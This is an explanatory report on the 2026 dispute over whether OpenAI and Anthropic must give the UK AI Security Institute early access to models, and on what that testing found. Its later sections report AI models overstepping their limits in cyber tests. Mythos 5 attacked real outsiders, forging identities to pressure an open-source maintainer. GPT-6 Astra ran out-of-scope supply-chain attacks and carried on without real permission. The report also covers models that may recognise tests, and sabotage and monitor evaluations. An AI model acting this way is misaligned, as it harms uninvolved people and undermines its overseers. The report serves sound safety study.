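# OpenAI and Anthropic between the White House and the UK AI Security Institute, September 2026

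## The companies, the two governments and their testers

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg a day later (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The White House wanted a US-first review, in which American officials test a new model before any foreign government receives it. This clashed with the established British practice of leading developers voluntarily letting AISI test their models before release. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give Britain access to models before release without getting into trouble with Washington, according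 to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The public learned of both the request and the reversal from newspapers. Politico's sources for the request were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official, according to the Reuters text in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The British official's confirmation means the story does not rely on those two people alone. Butcher (2026) writes of a ban in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, whereas Politico and Reuters described a request.

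OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Both build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

### The AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, established the institute as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted. Ministers wanted the state to have its own knowledge of AI, whose recent advances they called "impactful, rapid, and unpredictable" in the founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the new name better fitted the institute's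 focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

AISI is part of the government, not an independent regulator or a charity. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but that description may have been out of date by autumn 2026. When the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke at Imperial College London on 12 October, the government published Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) under the names of the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

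The institute also has close ties to the prime minister's office. Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. On 23 September, one day before Politico's story, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would give up both full-time posts at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. Nothing connects her move with the dispute. She stayed on as AISI's vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) had announced the July 2026 launch of the taskforce, a body at the centre of government. By November two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, led the institute, and both signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

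The AI Security Institute (AISI) is large for a government AI body. In mid-2026 it put its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, many of them from leading AI companies. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It also has priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion. Stan noted that Bloomberg called it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. On 24 October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which is nearly two years' funding at the earlier rate.

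No law obliges a company to give AISI a model. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would grant the institute statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark offered none and replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). When a peer asked about binding regulatory functions in October 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra spoke of the institute's commitment to scientific research and again left most AI systems to existing regulators, according to Parallel Parliament's other *AI Security Institute* entry (2025). AISI's access to unreleased models therefore depends on voluntary commitments, which are public promises or signed understandings that no court can enforce.

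### The American offices

AISI's nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding with its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2024. Such memorandums state an intention to cooperate and normally have no legal force. The companies agreed to give the institute new models both before and after public release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar deals, and a spokesperson said that the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements continued under updated memorandums, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

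CAISI assesses risks in cybersecurity, misuse and national security. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, it does not block releases, though its reviews could influence how and when a model comes out. On paper, then, CAISI and AISI do much the same job, and both rely on agreements rather than legal powers.

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is a White House office that advises the president on cybersecurity and makes policy. Politico named it as the office behind the September request. ONCD had earlier hosted a briefing for OpenAI, Anthropic and others while the administration was preparing an executive order on AI, The Information reported. Under the plan they heard about, intelligence and other agencies would review advanced models before release, and developers would voluntarily share those models up to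 90 days ahead. The plan thus gave a part in the review to agencies other than CAISI, which looks like the natural body to carry out a US-first review.

President Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking developers to submit advanced models voluntarily 30 days before release. Later that month the government still had no framework for these submissions, and AI companies were confused about who was in charge, according to Hiru News. The White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of one model, while the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, had imposed export controls restricting Anthropic's supply of its newest models to foreigners.

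### Testing before release

A developer can give outside specialists access to a newly trained model. The specialists test what the model can do in dangerous fields and how well its safeguards hold, then report their findings so the developer can fix weaknesses before releasing it to the public. AISI's research covers how far AI systems can assist cyberattacks, how well safety features prevent misuse, how reliably systems behave as intended, and whether a system could copy itself or evade human control.

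Testing a model's abilities takes a different set-up from testing its safeguards, and a tester who receives only the safeguarded version can properly test only the safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes both kinds of test. Anthropic switched off the cybersecurity safeguards to measure what its September models could do in a cyberattack. For biological weapons, it paired PhD-level biologists with AI experts in a tabletop exercise to see whether the models could match human specialists. To test the safeguards, it switched them on and hired two outside organisations to attack them, with automated attacks from a third, Gray Swan. It found no evidence of a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) of critical severity, the most serious kind.

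Governments test models before public release so that they have more time to prepare before any dangerous skills spread. The AI Security Institute compared the cyber skills of closed models, which a company runs on its own computers, with those of open models, which anyone can download. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If that pattern holds, a dangerous skill in a new frontier model will appear within months in an open model, which nobody can recall.

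In 2026 cabinets took up a subject previously left to specialists, because AI models had become able to find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Axios reports in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Anthropic judged its first such model, Claude Mythos, so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient, and that only a handful of organisations could use it at first. Jones (2026) recounts in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about what Mythos might do to the financial system. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called it "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers".

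The Trump administration had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails to beat China, but by early May it was considering a formal government role in vetting new models. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to each model without any power to stop its release, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). First access is useful because a model that helps an intruder break into a bank can also help the bank's engineers find and close the hole, if they get the model in time.

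### Fable, Mythos and the GPT-6 models

Anthropic responded to this double use by selling one underlying model in two configurations. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplies it only to vetted users through trusted access programmes. The first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, appeared in June 2026. The second, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, followed on 1 September, the day Axios published *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

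Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in software but will not develop exploits for them. If a user asks for an exploit or for penetration testing (a simulated break-in), the system passes the job to one of Anthropic's separate Opus models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they are the same model. Fable scored lower because Anthropic ran it with its safeguards on, so an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over some of the cybersecurity tasks.

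Vetted users of Mythos 5.1 come from cyber defence and the life sciences. Anthropic developed the life sciences scheme with the US government. At launch only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and AISI was not among its testers. Jones, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had never before bypassed the institute. After 1 September AISI could use Fable 5.1, which was on general sale, but it lacked the configuration in which the model's cyber and biological abilities are easiest to measure.

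OpenAI's most advanced model that month was GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September and rated "critical" for cybersecurity capability. According to Jones, AISI tested Astra in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI testing. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI limited the rollout of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, in June at the administration's request, but told the government that this was not its preferred long-term arrangement. OpenAI also runs a restricted-access programme called Daybreak, a counterpart to Anthropic's Project Glasswing. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) mentions both programmes.

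OpenAI and Anthropic released three more models on 22 September: OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, takes these to be the models that the White House wanted to keep from AISI until US authorities had tested them.

### Events from 1 September to 12 October 2026

- 1 September: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations.
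- 3 September: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tests that week.
- 9 September: Jones reports that Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI.
- 22 September: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.
- 22 September: President Trump and Prime Minister Andy Burnham meet at the United Nations in New York.
- 23 September: The Cabinet Office announces Jade Leung's change of post.
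- 24 September: Politico reports the White House request to OpenAI and Anthropic.
- 25 September: A British official confirms the report to Bloomberg.
- 9 October: Trump's AI task force says that developers must report security incidents involving their models.
- 11 October: The Telegraph reports that the US has reversed its decision.
- 12 October: Kanishka Narayan gives his speech on AI and security at Imperial College London.

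## What OpenAI and Anthropic had promised Britain

OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to work with Britain on understanding and reducing the risks of AI. In practice they had given AISI early access to models, but their published agreements with Britain contain no promise to give it new models before release. Whether holding a model back broke a promise depends on the wording of a few short documents and on separate agreements with AISI, whose terms neither company described when it wrote about them in 2025.

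### Promises, contracts and habits

No court can enforce a voluntary commitment. Contracts are voluntary too, but a party that breaks one may have to pay damages. Licence conditions are set by a regulator, which can withdraw the licence if a company ignores them. A drug company, for instance, cannot sell a medicine without a licence. AISI issues no licences, so it lacks this power.

A habit of cooperation is weaker than any of these. A company may hand over ten models in a row without ever promising to hand over the eleventh. If it withholds that model, the tester may feel let down, and may have hired staff expecting to receive it, but the company has broken no promise. A company that says "We have worked with AISI" is describing a habit, not promising to give AISI its models before release.

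In *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, Hersey (2025) noted that AI developers had made very public voluntary commitments on testing and transparency. Those commitments began at Bletchley Park.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

On 2 November 2023, at the first AI safety summit, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, to discuss testing. The UK government published the outcome as *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement, which is the host's record of what participants concluded. It is unsigned and has no clause on whether it is legally binding.

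The participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to test the next generation of models. They acknowledged that the risks of new models should be "rigorously assessed before and after they are deployed". That wording does not specify who does the testing. Developers took responsibility for designing and running safety tests. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate the models "developed within their countries", working with other governments "as appropriate". For GPT and Claude models, this gives the leading government role to the United States.

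Two passages in the statement help Britain. In one, the division of labour was not to reduce governments' responsibility to protect their citizens from models deployed in their countries, wherever developers had built them. In the other, governments planned to share test results, where they could do so safely, with the countries where a model would be deployed. But both passages concern what governments may or should do, and no company promises in the statement to give the new British institute a model.

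The UK government's own summaries were firmer than the statement itself. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the web page that introduces the statement, says the countries and companies "have agreed to collaborate" on testing, which goes further than recognising that collaboration is important. A government press release presented the outcome as a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models to the companies alone.

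The companies may also have made a firmer commitment outside the text. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reports that four major developers agreed during the summit to open their systems to testing before deployment. If OpenAI and Anthropic were among the four, this would be the nearest thing to a promise of early access. The same article cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to provide the access. Either the companies had understood the commitment more loosely than the government did, or most of them were slow to keep it. In both cases, Britain had a warning more than two years before the White House request that it could not count on what companies had agreed at a summit.

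### Seoul, May 2024

The next summit produced a longer text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. On 21 May 2024 Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to it. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The main promise was that each company would publish a safety framework. In it the company would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how it would stay below them. In the extreme case, it would not develop or release a model at all. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI policy documents, contains three passages that bear on outside testing:

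- The companies affirm their commitment to "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats. Red-teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses. The passage names no outside tester and sets no date.
- They will assess risks before deploying a model, and should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The examples are independent evaluators, "their home governments, and other bodies their governments deem appropriate".
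- They should share information too sensitive for publication with trusted actors, including "their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

The text defines a company's home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the US government. AISI could qualify as an independent evaluator, although part of the British government is an odd fit for that description. Otherwise it would qualify as a body that the company's home government deems appropriate, and the US government would decide. Britain had thus co-sponsored a text under which the White House could reasonably claim a say in whether AISI was a suitable tester for American models.

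Ministers in Seoul divided the work similarly. In their statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, they recognised a growing role in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions".

Statements made on the day also suggest that nobody thought access for AISI was settled. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the Korean minister, Lee Jong Ho, hoped that companies would build cooperative networks with the AI Safety Institute "in the future". Anna Makanju of OpenAI wrote that the company remained committed to collaborating with governments, and Michael Sellitto of Anthropic mentioned external experts, but neither named the institute.

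The commitments are voluntary by their own terms. A company may change how it meets them if it publishes the change and its reasons. Under a related clause, companies should explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. A company could therefore stop using AISI without breaching the commitments, but it would arguably have to explain its decision publicly.

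### The memoranda of 2025

In 2025 Britain signed a memorandum of understanding with each company. Peter Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February, the day before Kyle announced AISI's new name. Most of it concerns public services, scientific research and the economy. Anthropic presented it as a plan to bring Claude into services for British citizens.

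One sentence in it deals with AISI. The science department and Anthropic "will continue their research collaboration" through the company's partnership with the institute, to learn what AI systems can do and what security risks they pose, and then to reduce those risks. The sentence is a real promise because it is about the future and names AISI, but it does not mention unreleased models or set a minimum amount of collaboration.

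OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Kyle signed the second memorandum, according to MLex's *OpenAI, UK sign strategic partnership for AI infrastructure, security, justice* (2025). The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 21 July, has a section on exchanging technical information, under which the two sides "will collaborate to improve understanding of capabilities and security risks". This "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI, with a new programme for sharing technical information and possibly joint safety research. Early access does not appear here either. OpenAI described the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore", which fairly describes "may include" but understates "will collaborate".

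Both memoranda end with the same clause, under which they are voluntary and not legally binding, and do not affect any binding agreements. The last provision leaves room for other documents with more force, such as a confidentiality agreement or a contract governing how testers may use a model. Neither memorandum has an exception for objections from the US government.

### The agreements with AISI itself

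Such documents exist, but their contents are much less clear. On 12 September 2025 both companies published accounts of their work with the British and American testers. OpenAI wrote in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) that it had been among the first to enter "voluntary agreements" with both bodies. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions "our respective agreements with CAISI and AISI" and calls the work voluntary. The AI Security Institute welcomed the two accounts and described the collaborations as ongoing.

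Neither company set out the terms, so it is unclear from these accounts whether the agreements cover every frontier model or one project at a time, how much notice either side must give to end them, or whether the US government's wishes affect them. The companies' agreements with the American institute are publicly described as including access to new models before and after release. If the British agreements contain similar wording, any broken promise would most likely concern that access.

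OpenAI later supported AISI's Alignment Project. The project backs independent research on keeping AI systems reliable and controllable, according to Security on Screen's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This support does not commit OpenAI to handing over a model.

### The companies' own safety policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's own framework for catastrophic risks. In the version in force in September 2026, dated 8 July, Anthropic commits to publish a risk report every three to six months and to include evaluations by outside parties "as appropriate". The main text contains no promise to government testers.

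The policy requires outside review in two situations. Anthropic must bring in at least one external reviewer when a report covers models able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. It must also arrange a review whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, asks for one. But the reviewer receives the report, not the model, and Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days of sending it. The reports are not timed to model releases, so a review could easily come after a launch. AISI might qualify as a reviewer, but Anthropic could choose someone else.

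Anthropic also keeps a web page on how it meets its voluntary commitments. In the version of 23 July 2026, it wrote that it had worked with AISI, CAISI and others on additional testing, and that it collaborates with such bodies "for independent testing". In an older version, Anthropic listed eight voluntary commitments. The list includes the Seoul commitments but neither the Bletchley statement nor the British memorandum, so Anthropic does not seem to have counted those two as commitments of the same kind.

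OpenAI's language about outsiders is similarly general. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, says the company engages experts "across and beyond OpenAI". In a separate post on external testing, OpenAI said it supports a diverse group of organisations that can regularly evaluate frontier models, and often publishes summaries of tests done before release. Its policy is to use outside testers, but no particular tester is guaranteed a place. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

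The two companies' positions were close:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley statement, 2023 | Took part; no undertaking to supply models | Took part; no undertaking to supply models |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Agreed; outside evaluation "as appropriate" | Agreed; outside evaluation "as appropriate" |
| UK memorandum, 2025 | "Will continue" research collaboration through AISI partnership | "Will collaborate" on risks; wider AISI partnership "may" follow |
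| Agreement with AISI | Mentioned in 2025, without terms | Mentioned in 2025, without terms |
| Own safety framework | Outside review of some risk reports | General language on outside experts |

Anthropic's promise is slightly firmer, because "continue" takes an existing level of work as its starting point. OpenAI's is broader and vaguer.

### Three ways of holding a model back

If a company withholds one new model from AISI, both before and after release, it breaks no company undertaking in the Bletchley statement. The Seoul commitments still require the company to assess the model and have outsiders attack it, but it can use CAISI or a private firm. A single refusal probably doesn't breach either memorandum, because a research collaboration can continue without one model if AISI still receives others. But the memoranda exist to improve understanding of what AI systems can do, and withholding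 the most capable system arguably defeats this purpose more than withholding a minor one. If a company withheld every new model, AISI would have little left to collaborate on, and it would be fair to call that a breach. Anthropic's decision not to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI concerned one model, so the published texts permit it, but only narrowly.

OpenAI and Anthropic would break none of their published promises by giving AISI a model only after American officials had reviewed it. The Bletchley, Seoul and memorandum texts do not set an order among governments or guarantee AISI a number of days. If anything, the summit texts favour the home government. If American testers used all of the 30 days before release that President Trump's June order asked for, AISI would have no days left, even though no one had refused it early access, unless the developer submitted the model earlier or postponed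 the launch.

Finally, a company might give AISI a model only on release day. This would not breach the memoranda, because researchers can study a model after its launch. OpenAI had written in 2025 that its safeguards work with AISI was ongoing and not tied to an individual launch. The Bletchley participants did want models assessed before deployment, but the developer's own tests and an American review would meet that. However, the undertaking that Computer Weekly reported from Bletchley was specifically about testing before deployment, so a company that had given it would break it by waiting until release day or by withholding the model altogether.

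On the published record, the companies could hold a model back in any of these ways without clearly breaking a written promise. They would be departing from a practice that Britain had good reason to value but had not made an obligation. The main qualification is the Seoul duty to explain changes, which would apply wherever AISI's tests had been part of how a company assessed its models.

### Whether an American objection cancels the promise

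A senior US official told Politico that the White House made the request "because they're American companies", as Stan reported. This reason could be extended into an argument that a company must obey the law of its own country and cannot promise a foreign government otherwise. Britain knew this when it dealt with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the summit texts gave home governments the leading role. On this argument, every promise to Britain depended on an unwritten condition that Washington did not object, so once Washington objected, the promises lapsed and the companies owed Britain nothing.

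OpenAI had written that, although its mission is global, working closely with the US government "best advances democratic AI". In a post on American legislation, it also argued that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, through a stronger CAISI. That post was mainly about whether Washington or the states should be in charge, so it does not show that OpenAI wanted Britain to wait. Still, British officials could hardly have thought that OpenAI gave the two governments equal priority.

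The best reply is that the law comes before a promise, but the White House, by Politico's account, only made a request. If the US government had made it illegal to share a model with AISI, the companies would have had an excuse, since a promise can't oblige anyone to break the law. A company may have strong reasons to grant its own government's request, but it is still choosing to do so. And a promise that lapses whenever a third party objects gives Britain no assurance when it would need it.

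The wording of the memoranda strengthens this reply. The drafters in Seoul explicitly gave home governments a say. A year later, Kyle, Amodei and Altman signed memoranda with no such condition. All three had seen the condition in the earlier document, so it is awkward to read it into memoranda that left it out.

Washington had also encouraged cooperation with Britain. When the American institute signed its agreements with both companies in 2024, NIST, the standards agency that housed it, announced that the institute would work closely with its British partners to give the companies feedback. NIST later publicised security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic that came from CAISI's work with AISI. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain, the two governments planned to advance the partnership between their institutes and to improve understanding of "the most advanced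 model capabilities". This support did not give AISI a right to receive models directly from American companies, but it makes it harder to argue that everyone had always understood British access to depend on American permission for each model.

Even if the objection excused the companies for a time, it did not necessarily end their promises. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, so it expected the sharing to happen later. An excuse of that kind suspends an obligation until the obstacle is gone. The distinction mattered after the American reversal that The Straits Times relayed in October, because Britain would have needed new promises only if the old ones had lapsed.

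The reply seems stronger than the argument when applied to the memoranda, but weaker when applied to the Seoul commitments, which explicitly give home governments a say. This difference matters little for either text, because neither promises early access. It would matter a great deal for the companies' separate agreements with AISI. If those firmly promise access before release, with no exception for American objections, then a company that held back a model at the White House's request broke its word.

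## What early access gave the British testers and the companies

Early access let AISI test versions of frontier models that ordinary customers could not use, and OpenAI and Anthropic had their models tested by a British government team. The promises behind the tests were vague about the terms, so the tests themselves are the best evidence of how useful the access was.

### The parts of early access

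How much a tester learns depends on the model version, the safeguards the developer removes, the time available, the information that comes with the model, and the freedom to publish.

A tester may receive a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, instead of the final product. AISI describes the Claude Opus 4.5 it tested in 2025 as a "pre-release snapshot". If the developer keeps training the model after the test, the results may not hold for the version customers get. A developer can also give a tester several versions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received an ordinary checkpoint of Astra, one without the usual refusals on biology, and two with safeguards in place.

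Developers use two main layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they add classifiers, which are separate filters that scan a conversation and block dangerous content. AISI can switch off the developers' cyber classifiers because it is a trusted testing partner, according to its *Incident Report*. Safeguards can hide much of what a model is able to do. According to OpenAI's figures, Astra with standard safeguards completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that demonstrates a software flaw by using it. In the setting that OpenAI reserves for vetted defenders, it completed 92%.

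Testers need time for many attempts because a model may succeed at a hard task only occasionally. Neither OpenAI nor AISI has said how many days AISI had with Astra, but Apollo Research, a private safety lab, had three.

The most useful information is often the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. AISI could read Astra's raw chain of thought, whereas customers get a summary at most. Apollo could read Astra's too, but it couldn't read that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

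The terms on which AISI may publish its findings are not public. OpenAI included AISI's main results in its system card on the day it released Astra, along with AISI's list of their limitations. AISI published its own, fuller report 25 days later.

Anyone can pay to test a model after release, but they get the safeguarded version without the raw chain of thought. OpenAI may also restrict or suspend their accounts if they repeatedly try to chain exploits together, as AISI testers do. By the time they find a serious flaw, every other customer already has the model.

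### The record from 2024 to September 2026

AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024. That April, it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. The agreement led to two joint reports in late 2024, one on an unreleased model from each company. The two governments tested side by side, and no rule required one to finish first. They were still working together in July 2026, when AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the cyber skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model.

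The main tests of the two companies' models that AISI has made public are these:

| Published | Model | Test or finding |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Joint US-UK test before release |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | Joint US-UK test before release |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | Tests for unintended behaviour; Opus 4.5 before release |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Significant improvement in multi-step simulated cyberattacks |
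| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Unauthorised actions against real outsiders |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised attacks in simulation; tested before release |

AISI has also tested whether four Claude models, including Mythos Preview, would sabotage AI safety research. It gave them research tasks and a chance to undermine the work quietly. None did so unprompted, according to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*.

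Some of this work was not tied to a launch. In 2025, AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to study how training data can be poisoned. In 2026, it attacked the internal monitors that frontier AI companies use to watch their own models.

It is harder to establish what changed before any particular release. NIST publicised some security improvements, and a December 2025 UK government summary of two years of AISI's tests reported that safeguards were improving, though every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. Neither account shows that a company postponed or cancelled a launch because of AISI, and the Astra system card does not attribute any specific change to AISI's results.

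### A simulated break-in with GPT-5.5

AISI's standard cyber tests use ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into without help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step intrusion into a company's network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Only Mythos Preview had done so before. GPT-5.5 failed on a second range, which simulates an industrial control system. No model had completed that range at that point.

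Two successes in ten attempts would be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, since only one has to work. But the ranges had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies better to a poorly guarded network than to a bank's. AISI separately tested OpenAI's safeguards against malicious cyber use.

### Mythos 5 and the outsiders

In July 2026 an AISI test went wrong, and AISI learned more from the failure than it had planned to learn from the test. It was comparing an old cyber range with a new one and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the models open internet access so that they could download tools. Mythos 5 had been available to vetted users since June, so AISI was using its special access to test a model that was already released.

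In 10 of the 122 runs, models took actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases the models had come close to succeeding.

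AISI's security team noticed the unusual traffic on 28 July, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour. It published its report a week later and accepted part of the blame. Some of the instructions contained mistakes that made the task look impossible by permitted means. Nobody had told the models not to target people on the internet, and AISI had no live monitoring of the runs. These errors do not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the model acted this way even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI also searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

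Anthropic did not dispute the facts. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it stressed that the model had been running without cyber safeguards and that AISI had deliberately given it internet access. It nevertheless acknowledged that the model's behaviour had contributed to the incident, along with failures in security controls, and it paused some external cyber tests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported unauthorised actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, matching AISI's count.

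AISI's researchers tested whether Mythos 5 had taken the outsiders for part of the simulation by rebuilding the situation with simulated people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model did often reason that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case. The model's belief that its targets were simulated is therefore a weak defence, at least as a reason to expect better behaviour outside a test.

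AISI and Anthropic disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models had simply recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The same question applies to Mythos 5.1. eWeek reported that the model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's own simulations, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, so the institute could not check that improvement beforehand.

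### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI took the opposite approach with its next model, Astra. Before the release, it wrote that it would have "relevant government agencies" test the model and would recommend security controls to outside testers for the riskier work. AISI was one of those testers. Jones dated AISI's work to the week of the release, and OpenAI included the results in the system card on 3 September, so AISI may have had only a few days for at least some of the tests.

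AISI used what it had learned in July to design a new test. It placed Astra in a simulation of a difficult cyber challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. AISI counted how often Astra carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that the target relies on) against projects outside the scope of the challenge.

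When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they more explicitly ruled it out, the number fell to 2 of 500. One clear sentence in the instructions thus prevented most of the attacks, which is useful for anyone running such a model to know. In a subset of runs that AISI considered more likely to produce attacks, Astra's reasoning always mentioned the permitted scope, but Astra often went beyond it anyway. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes carried on after receiving only automated replies.

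Astra's reasoning also often included the possibility that the environment was simulated. AISI said that if Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world, and began follow-up experiments. However, the Mythos 5 case is a reason not to rely on this explanation, because that model had been wrong about what was simulated. In a separate test, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

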